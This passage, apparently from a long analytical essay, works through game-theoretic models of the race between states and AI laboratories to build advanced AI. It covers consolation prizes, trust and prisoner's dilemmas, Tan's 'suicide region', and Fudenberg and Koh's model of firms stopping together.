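The calculation is different against a rival that races. A state that pauses then has an 18.2% chance of winning, and the rival's 82% chance already carries a 12.3% risk of catastrophe. If the state races too, its chance of a safe win rises to 42.5% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 15%. It gains 24.3 points of safe victory and adds only 2.7 points of danger, so the balance is

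0.243 × (1 − L) = 0.027 × L

and L has to be 0.90. The two calculations show where this model and RAND's part company. In RAND's game the second racer adds no danger, so no second prize below the first will stop it. Here it adds a little, so a very good one will.

Roussel and colleagues state the conditions as thresholds for C. A state should pause in reply to a pause if

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P / 0.15 − 1

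where P is its chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. With σ at 0.1 and P at 0.5, this is 0.777 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 2.59, so C must be at least 2.59W − 1. A state should pause even against a racer if

C ≥ 0.85 × W × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P / 0.15 − 1

which is 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 9.86, so C must be at least 9.86W − 1. The next table turns these thresholds into consolation prizes.

| Value of catastrophe | Prize needed to pause if the rival pauses | Prize needed to pause if the rival races |
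|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| −2 | None | 0.70 |
| −5 | None | 0.39 |
| −9 | None | None |

A state that considers a catastrophe very bad will join a pause it trusts even without a consolation prize. If the winner takes everything, equal states both race when C is below 1.59, a region Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86, in the region called Trust, both may pause or both may race. Above 8.86, in Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. A consolation prize lowers both thresholds. With a prize of 0.5, Trust begins at 0.29 and Safe Harmony at 3.93.

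More luck also lowers the prize needed for a mutual pause. If σ is 0.2, it falls from 0.61 to 0.43 at C = 0.

The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys is often about 5%, but researchers give higher odds to broader disasters such as a permanent loss of control. If the risk were 5% and racing still gave the same boost in speed, the prize needed for a mutual pause would rise from 0.61 to 0.87, so someone who expects racing to be fairly safe will want nearly as much for second place as for first.

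### Why the laggard needs a better prize than the leader

Suppose one state has a lead of 0.1, equal to two-thirds of the speed a racer gains by cutting safety. If both states make the same choice, the leader now wins 73% of the time. The table shows how large the consolation prize must be, with C at 0, for each state to pause if the other does too.

| | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning if it alone races | Prize needed |
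|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73% | 92% | 0.28 |
| Equal rival | 50% | 82% | 0.61 |
| Laggard | 27% | 62% | 0.74 |

The leader has little to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard can more than double its chances by racing. This fits Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players who were behind tended to take more risks, though the evidence for that pattern was weak. In this model, the consolation prize needed to make stopping worthwhile for the laggard never exceeds 0.81, however far behind it falls.

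Of the two consolation prizes, only a state's own affects its decision. A mutual pause needs a prize of 0.28 for the leader and 0.74 for the laggard, so the leader's offer to the laggard matters most. It is also the offer most likely to have to be honored. A leader that would be happy to pause may conclude that only trust is missing, when the laggard lacks a good enough reason to pause.

Suppose the winner takes all and C is 1, with the same lead of 0.1. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so both race. The leader has the payoffs of a trust dilemma, while the laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that the leader had stopped wouldn't persuade the laggard to stop, because the laggard would see a chance to win by racing. A consolation prize of 0.48 for the laggard would make the mutual pause stable.

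When the lead is larger, the leader may pause alone, a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. With a lead of 0.2, a winner-take-all prize and C at 2, the leader prefers to pause even while the laggard races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and its own AI will be safe. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It follows from the equations that Subversion is possible only when the lead is more than about 0.13. With a consolation prize of 0.35, the laggard would pause too.

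### A prize that slows the race by degrees

Treating the decision as a choice between racing and pausing may make these thresholds look sharper than they are. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how fast to go, so a better consolation prize slows them gradually. Every laboratory keeps a stake, B, if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize, Π. Their speed depends on the prize's share of the total value, Π / (Π + 3B).

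In Gan's main case, Π is three times B, so a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. Raising that to a half would halve the prize's share of the total. The incentive to hurry depends on that share multiplied by how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, so this change has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive, which Gan does in another case.

| Loser's total as a share of the winner's | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
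|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 50% | 29 months | 49% |
| 100% | 55 months | 12% |

The 75% is still an assumption, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. A consolation prize too small to make anyone stop might still gain 11 months, but someone who checks only whether it reaches a threshold would consider it worthless.

### What counts as stopping

In both the RAND game and Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody wins even if both sides hold back. "Pausing" in these models means developing AI slowly and safely, although Roussel and colleagues use their model to argue for a moratorium on superintelligence. If a moratorium held, nobody would win or lose, and the consolation prize would play a different role.

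*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, models a complete halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If only one side builds it, that side either wins, or loses control of its AI and ruins both. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The essay assumes losing is as bad as winning is good.

Put winning at 100, losing at −100 and catastrophe at −900, and let q be the chance that the builder loses control. Breaking the halt is worth

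(1 − q) × 100 − q × 900 = 100 − 1,000q

which is positive only if q is below 10%. Above that, a state that trusts its rival to stop would rather stop too. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 1%.

The value of losing doesn't enter that calculation, because a state that builds while its rival has truly stopped can't come second. If q is 5%, the state will break the halt no matter how large a consolation prize its rival promises.

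The consolation prize matters again once a state suspects that its rival is building in secret, because a better prize can make it worth keeping an agreement the state can't fully verify. Suppose q is 20%, so building alone is worth −100. If losing is also worth −100, a state should stop only if it is at least 44% sure that the rival has stopped. That threshold falls to 29% if losing is worth 0, and to 17% if losing is worth 50.

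A better consolation prize can also make both sides prefer racing to stopping. If losing is worth 50 and q is 5%, a joint race gives each side 0.95 × 75 − 0.05 × 900 ≈ 26, compared with 0 from a halt. Both would race even if they could make a binding agreement to stop, a situation the essay calls Deadlock. If losing is worth −100, the same race is worth −45 to each side, and both would prefer a halt, though neither could trust the other to keep it.

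Two economists, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, find something similar for companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances steadily at a speed of g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. When the risk per unit of time is the same at any distance beyond the safe level, the outcome depends on which range it falls in:

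- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a pause, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and a permanent race isn't.

The lower limit is the growth in profit that both firms give up by keeping to the safe pace together. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing briefly while its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

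If the rival's progress does less harm, so that β falls to 0.5, the lower limit rises to 0.75 and a risk of 0.6 no longer allows a pause. With softer competition, the firms get rich faster by racing together, so they have more to lose by waiting. β measures how much one firm suffers from the other's success, which isn't quite a consolation prize because neither firm ever wins outright.

These results don't contradict the RAND model. A better consolation prize makes restraint easier if AI is coming anyway and states are choosing how carefully to build it. But when they are choosing whether to build it at all, the prize can make a halt harder to achieve, unless a state forfeits it by racing. A promise to share the benefits with a rival that stopped would still make restraint easier without discouraging a halt, provided the rival believed the promise.

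### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Most of the public argument is about which of the two games AI resembles, and judging by the models, the answer seems to depend on numbers the two camps disagree about. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI is a trust dilemma, and their example values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a joint race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) With those values, stopping is the better choice if a state is more than about 11% sure that its rival will stop too, because it would give up 8 by racing against a rival that stopped and only 1 by stopping against one that raced.

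This requires very little trust because mutual restraint is assumed to be worth five times as much as racing alone, which is the first assumption an advocate of racing would reject. Katzke and Futerman say their argument survives even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The game does remain a trust dilemma in that case, but the trust required rises steeply. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

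*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the opposing case from Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, which gives its rival time to respond. He thinks building AGI would amount to using it, and that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because otherwise a rival that built AGI secretly and kept it under control would win.

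Ash is right that a state should build if it knows its rival is building. In the essay's model, this holds at any risk short of certain catastrophe. But his 50% threshold is right only for someone who considers catastrophe as bad as winning is good, because breaking a halt is then worth (1 − q) × 100 − q × 100, where q is the probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks extinction is nine times as bad should stop once the risk reaches 10%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could make sense.

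A commenter on the essay questions how it weighs the gain from winning against the loss from extinction. A victor who gained the reachable universe's resources might see winning as an even larger gain than extinction is a loss. The commenter adds that leaders seldom think on that scale, but an individual leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Either belief would push the threshold back towards 50% or beyond. A state's leaders may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma while its citizens face a trust dilemma.

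Other critics doubt the risk. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". He treats the lost advantage as the main harm, which is reasonable only if the danger of losing control is small. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps writes about how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If that is right, the shared cost c in the RAND game is smaller than it looks, and might even be negative. At c = 0, restraint would be stable only if the consolation prize were as large as the first prize. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, but they assume that speed adds danger without showing that it does.

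In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, Roussel and colleagues concede that their evidence is inconclusive and that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But a poll showing that people worry about extinction doesn't show whether their government puts C at 0.5 or at 5, and in the winner-take-all models those two values lead to opposite choices.

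The fact that companies and states are racing doesn't show that racing is rational either, since they may have misjudged the game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or soldiers, and a neighbour's hurry to bring one in is poor evidence of which it holds.

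The strongest reason to doubt the trust-dilemma view is that it has to be true of both sides. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one government puts the risk of losing control at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The first would stop if it could trust the second to stop. The second would build whether or not the first stopped, so the first should build too. Raising the second government's estimate above 10% would do more to bring about a halt than any reassurance about the first government's intentions. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model in which cooperation requires both sides to agree that the danger exceeds the advantage of being first.

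### The same prize under different names

The models use different letters for the consolation prize, and sometimes the same letter for different things.

| Model | A safe winner gets | A safe loser gets | In a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test for racing | W | L | Both get D |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e, where e is enmity | Both get 0 |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B | Both pay an expected cost c |
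| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage | Both get −C |
| Gan | B + Π | B | All get 0 |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | W | L, set equal to −W | Both get D |

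## Why might developers race even when they expect to lose by it?

In the models above, a developer that fears a catastrophe enough will stop if it trusts its rival to stop too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear makes no difference once a race is under way. Two rational rivals may each rush to deploy AGI even though both expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed it, and a catastrophe ten times worse would not slow them down.

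### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan builds on the theory of real options, which economists use to study investments that can't be undone. A firm that can postpone such an investment often should, because it may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake. In a race, postponing also gives a rival the chance to go first. Even so, the economist Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two rivals may both hold off if the technology is uncertain enough. In models like hers, a failed investment harms only the firm that made it, whereas Tan studies what happens when one firm's failure ruins everybody.

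Two players can each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader, with an expected payoff of

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other is the follower, with an expected payoff of

SπV − (1 − π)D

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of a safe AGI. It tends to grow as the technology improves, with random ups and downs.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research makes progress.
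- S is the follower's share of V, which serves as its consolation prize. Tan expects it to be close to 0.
- D is the harm that a catastrophe does to each player, written here as a positive number.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy.

Suppose V is 100, π is 0.8, S is 0, D is 400 and I is 10. The leader expects 80 − 80 − 10 = −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody deployed. But the follower expects −80, so a player that thinks its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, because it would rather lose 10 than 80.

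Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of going first:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

D drops out because each player faces the same 20% chance of the same disaster whether it leads or follows, so the disaster can't affect which it prefers. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

| Harm from catastrophe (D) | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
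|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 400 | −10 | −80 | 70 |
| 4,000 | −730 | −800 | 70 |

Two thresholds follow from the payoffs. Going first beats following once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which is 12.5 in the example. Going first beats having no AGI at all only once V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

which is 112.5. Between 12.5 and 112.5 lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where each player deploys to forestall the other and expects to lose by it. If D rises to 4,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one climbs to 1,012.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players race at a loss.

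When the winner takes everything, any D above 0 creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a share, the region exists only when D is more than SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). (Tan prints a different condition, which still contains V, but this is the one his two thresholds imply.)

Even a player that waited for the upper threshold would deploy earlier than is best for the two players together, because it counts only the harm to itself. Counting the harm to both raises the threshold in the example to 212.5.

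Tan thinks the model fits recent events, since the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. This is weak evidence, because rapid progress in AI would increase both investment and alarm even if no one was racing at an expected loss.

### What a share for the follower does to the timing

Moving one unit of value from the leader to the follower narrows the gap between them by two, so S strongly affects when players deploy. With π at 0.8 and I at 10, the value at which going first becomes worthwhile is as follows.

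| Follower's share (S) | Value at which players deploy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.45 | 125 |
| 0.5 | Never |

At an equal split, nobody gains by going first, and the follower also saves the cost of deployment.

Deploying later leaves more time for safety research. Suppose V doubles every year, λ is 0.5 a year, and V reaches 12.5 just as π reaches 80%. If S is 0, a player deploys at that moment, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If S is 0.4, the player deploys about 2.1 years later, when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to 7%. If D is 400, each player's expected payoff at the moment of deployment improves from −80 to about −8.

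The share that removes the suicide region altogether is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

or 0.47 in the first example and 0.497 if D is 4,000. When the catastrophe is very bad, only something close to an equal split is enough. This is a far more demanding standard than the thresholds in the RAND model, because Tan's players have already given up hope that the other will hold back.

Under Tan's other remedy, a developer would post collateral before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the collateral would have to be 2D, or 800 in the example, and admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. In his equation, however, the developer loses the collateral only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under his rule it loses the money whether or not the AI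 is safe. If forfeiture were certain, 2(1 − π)D, or 160, would be enough. A smaller sum would also help, since forfeiting 70 would wipe out the advantage of going first when V is 100. But the scheme needs an authority that can collect from both rivals, and the United States and China have none.

### Developers who trust only themselves

The catastrophe cancels exactly only if both players' AI is equally safe. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With S at 0, the advantage of going first becomes

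π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

and D is back, but as a reason to hurry. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. With D at 400 it is worth 40, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer should go first even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Deploying costs it 10 plus an expected 80 from catastrophe, while leaving the job to its rival costs an expected 120.

Both sides can reason this way at once, though at most one can be right. Tan finds versions of the argument in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified competing at the frontier partly by citing his own company's approach to safety.

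Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race. If it only persuades people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises, and the only other change is that developers who trust only themselves hurry more. But developers would probably also learn from an accident that their own AI is less safe than they believed. If they cut their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, the value at which they deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. That is still low, so Tan's conclusion mostly holds, unless the accident also makes each side expect the other to stop.

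### Firms that divide money between speed and safety

Tan's players decide only when to deploy, while the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if it does. They find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, but the firms race anyway.

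Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained the firms' reasoning to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches. Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simpler example than their model has the same kind of cutoff. Each firm spends a share s of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to the square of its spending on speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability s. A safe win is worth 100, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm. With N equal firms, each does best to spend a share of (N − 1) / (3N − 1) on speed.

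| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected value of reaching AGI first | Expected value if another firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −75 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −82 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −86 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −93 |

The critical number of firms is three. With five firms, a firm loses 14 on average if it reaches AGI first, but 86 if another firm does.

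A firm's caution protects people only if that firm wins. With two equal firms, each wins half the time, and with ten, each wins a tenth of the time, so each firm has less reason to be careful as the number of firms grows. The benefit of spending more on speed also shrinks as rivals enter, but more slowly.

If each of five firms would lose 3,000 instead of 300 in a catastrophe, they cut their spending on speed from 29% to 5%. They respond to the size of the disaster because each firm controls the safety of its own AI. Yet their expected loss from being the first to reach AGI grows from 14 to 52. Even with this extra care, every firm would be better off if none of them built AGI.

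### What policy could change

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can make people better off in some circumstances.

Consolidation can make the race safer. In the example above, going from five firms to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 20% and makes reaching AGI worthwhile again. The example leaves out what fewer owners might do with the power AGI gave them.

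Limits on resources, such as caps on computing power, can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the chance of doom, because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting the ones that remain. A government that capped computing power in an industry of two or three firms might delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

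**Commitment devices** let a firm bind itself to a slower, safer approach. If the commitment is credible, the firm's rivals should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. Gan's model of three laboratories gives a weaker result. When one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound all three.

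In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals don't always do the same. With N laboratories, the others slow down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake that every surviving laboratory keeps. That multiple is 3 for three laboratories and 15 for five. If there are many laboratories and the prize is moderate, the rivals would speed up instead.

**A cautious public project** would add a competitor, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed can offer a safer route to AGI and also make private firms more careful. The cancellation effect suggests one reason. Beating an equally reckless rival leaves the total danger unchanged, but beating a much safer project increases the danger to everyone, including the winning firm. In Tan's example with D at 4,000, a player's expected loss is 200 if it lets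 a project that is 95% safe go first and 730 if it deploys its own 80%-safe AGI. The public project must have a real chance of winning, though, or private firms have no reason to take it into account.

Gan finds that requiring laboratories to put more computing power into safety can also lead them to race harder. If every laboratory has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories raise the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if they kept capability research at 50%.

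The negative value of winning may also explain why people who run AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that such appeals can be self-interested, because a rule that slows everyone can leave each firm better off. A firm may also hope that the rules will hurt its rivals more than itself, so its appeal for regulation is not good evidence that it expects winning to leave it worse off.

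### When a worse catastrophe does deter

Tan says that a large D, the size of the catastrophe, can't stop the race, while RAND and Roussel et al. find that a large enough danger makes restraint stable. They disagree about what happens if one player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will certainly deploy instead, at the same moment and with an equally dangerous AI, so restraint changes only who causes the catastrophe. If any of those assumptions fails, restraint lowers the total risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters.

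Suppose that if the first player waits, the rival deploys with probability r and nobody deploys with probability 1 − r. In the original example, the player's expected loss is 80r from waiting and 10 from deploying, so it should deploy if r is above 12.5%. If D is 4,000, the expected losses are 800r and 730, so r has to be above 91%. If D is 40,000, r has to be above 99%. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a player unless it is nearly certain that its rival will deploy anyway.

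If the rival is certain to wait, deploying is worth −10 and waiting is worth 0. So if each side's only choice is whether to deploy, the suicide region is a trust dilemma, and both could also settle on waiting. Tan sets that possibility aside by assuming by default that the opponent will accelerate. He accepts, though, that a leader who could verify that its rival was unable to deploy would go back to weighing costs and benefits.

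His comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. He argues that fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear attacker because the value of victory needed to justify a first strike rises with D. That value, (I + (1 − π)D) / π, is also his upper threshold for deploying AGI when the winner takes all. Nuclear powers come out as more cautious only because Tan assumes that a country that doesn't strike stays at peace, while one that doesn't deploy AGI will soon be subject to someone else's.

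The assumption about timing matters too. If one player's restraint led the other to take an extra year over safety, raising π from 80% to 88%, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 800 to 480 when D is 4,000. The expected loss from deploying would still be 730, so the player should wait even if it knew its rival would eventually deploy. A rival that no longer fears being overtaken might well take that year. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related argument that a country's own racing makes its opponents more likely to race, which means r is partly under its control.

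More rivals make restraint less useful. If each rival has an independent 30% chance of deploying, r is 30% with one rival and 92% with seven. With D at 4,000, a player should wait if it faces one such rival but rush if it faces seven.

Economists don't all agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that the danger is greatest with two competitors, though a year later he helped write the paper that warns against fragmentation. In his 2025 model, each player chooses how powerful and unrestrained to make its technology. If any player reaches an unknown level, it triggers a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player.

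A player behind the most reckless one can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions, without adding any danger, so it always catches up. The risk of catastrophe does restrain the most reckless player, because going further would raise that risk for everyone, including itself. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they can become.

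Polborn's results can be alarming even when nobody cares much about winning. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to the power of the technology. If a technology that is 10% more powerful beats its only rival 57% of the time, the safest equilibrium for two players has a 7% chance of catastrophe. If it wins 95% of the time, the chance is 42%. With ten players and the same two contests, the figures fall to about 3% and 34%. (The simpler formula that Polborn plots gives lower figures for ten players, because it rules out only small cuts in safety.)

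The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of adding rivals because they differ over whose carelessness matters. In the five-firm example above, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, so adding rivals makes its own carelessness less likely to cause harm. In Polborn's model, the player in front endangers everyone whether or not it wins. Adding rivals doesn't change that danger, and it makes a small cut in safety less likely to win the contest.

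Polborn's historical example shows that the benefit of holding back depends on what the rival does. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, heard that an atomic explosion might ignite the oceans. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, though he later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. Giving up the bomb would have avoided the risk only if Germany didn't build one either, since a German bomb would have carried the same risk.

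A developer that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is making a claim about r. A laboratory in fifth place can plausibly make this claim, since closing down would probably change little. The claim is least plausible for the leader, because if it slowed down, its followers would have less to copy and some of their progress would slow as well.

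## Could rivals stop together if each kept what it had?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which one firm's decision to stop can lead its rival to stop too. Two firms develop a dangerous technology, and each can stop for good at any time. Each can also watch the other, whereas a player in the single-round games described earlier had to guess what its rival was doing. As a consolation prize, a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, although a rival that carries on can take some of its customers.

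Both firms advance at the same speed, so a firm's level of technology is how long it has raced. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only while at least one of them is still advancing. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's level, and it never falls as that level rises. It is as if disaster strikes at some unknown level of technology, and firms that stop before reaching it can safely use what they have.

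### Why the race ends if each firm can see the other

A firm deciding whether to develop AI a little further compares the percentage this would add to its profits with the chance of losing them all. Another month of development that would permanently raise profits by 3% is worth a 2% chance of disaster, but not a 4% chance.

The race can't go beyond a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stand still. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees this, has no reason to go on alone, and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race and keep its share of the market. Racing on would be worse, because the next step isn't worth the danger even against a rival that stands still, and is worth less against one that keeps moving. The same argument works for more than two firms, as long as each can see the others stop.

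There is also a floor, the level at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never left the starting point) would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its next step, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms can't both stop below the floor either, because each would do better by continuing once the other had stopped.

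In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at two different levels below it. They always stop together if doing so gives each of them a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier point would.

### What a steeper prize does

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's own progress raises the value of what it sells at a rate β. Its market share depends on its lead over its rival, and γ measures how sharply. The danger starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. The ceiling is then

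(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For two firms that are level, β + γ/2 is the rate at which a small step forward raises profits, with β coming from better technology and γ/2 from customers taken from the rival. The ceiling is the point where the danger has grown to match that rate.

The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2.

| γ | Market share of a firm one unit behind | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
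|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.4 | 5.5 | 98% |

If the firms could agree on when to stop, they would choose 1.0 in every row. They would split the market equally wherever they stopped together, so the only benefit of going further would be better technology. When γ is 1, competition for customers leads them to continue to 3.5 instead, and each still gets half the market. Their technology is better, but not by enough to justify raising the chance of disaster from 22% to 78%.

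When the prize is very steep, the firms stop short of the ceiling. In the equilibrium where one particular firm always stops first, the firms stop at different points once γ is above about 1.8. With γ at 3 and a discount rate of 0.1, the first firm stops at about 3.9 and the second at about 4.2, by which point the chance of disaster is 89%. The first firm gets about 26% of the market. It would get half if both continued to the ceiling, but it would probably not survive to that point.

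Greater danger deters these firms. If λ₀ doubles to 0.4 and γ is 1, the ceiling falls from 3.5 to 1.7, and if λ₀ is 0.8 they stop at once. A firm that stops at the ceiling removes all the remaining danger, because its rival stops too. Greater danger gave Tan's players no reason to hold back, because their restraint left the total danger unchanged.

A consolation prize helps only if it reduces the percentage a firm gains from its next step. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits by some percentage, but the size of that loss doesn't affect the ceiling, so making it less painful to fall behind would not make the firms stop any sooner. A guaranteed income would make them stop sooner. Suppose each firm in the market-share example also had an income as large as its market profits, which it would lose only in a disaster. With γ at 1, the next step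 would raise its total income at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The ceiling would fall to 1.7, and the chance of disaster by the time the firms reached it would be 39%.

### When the danger outlasts the race

An AI that is no longer being improved may still be dangerous to run. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case in an appendix, where the danger stays at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. Stopping then keeps the danger from growing but doesn't remove it, so firms have less reason to stop. With the same β, κ and λ₀ as before, the ceiling disappears once γ reaches 0.2, which is a mild contest where a firm one unit behind still has 45% of the market. The firms might still stop, but the argument no longer guarantees that they will.

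The appendix also considers firms that each add to the danger. The ceiling then depends on how dangerous one firm is by itself, because the last firm to stop faces only that danger. If one firm alone is half as dangerous as two, the ceiling at γ = 1 rises from 3.5 to 5.2.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that has stopped loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's work.

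The paper's example uses simpler profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β = 0.25. The danger is constant at λ = 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and the discount rate r is 0.1. The danger exceeds α from the start, so each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other had stopped.

Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profits per unit of time, and racing forever is worth 1.18 times those profits. The table compares two other options. In the last column, the rival has already stopped, and the firm keeps racing until it finds out.

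| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

With an average delay of 20, stopping first is worth less than racing for ever. If each firm expects the other to race, both will, and disaster is certain in the end. This can happen whenever the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

which is 15 here. Even then, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

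If the average delay is shorter than 15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so both may keep racing past the ceiling while they wait for the other to stop. Economists call this a war of attrition. When the delay is short, neither firm can gain much by waiting, while every moment of joint racing is as dangerous as before. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot is then of the same order as the average delay. In the example, an overshoot of 0.1 would add about a 10% chance of disaster.

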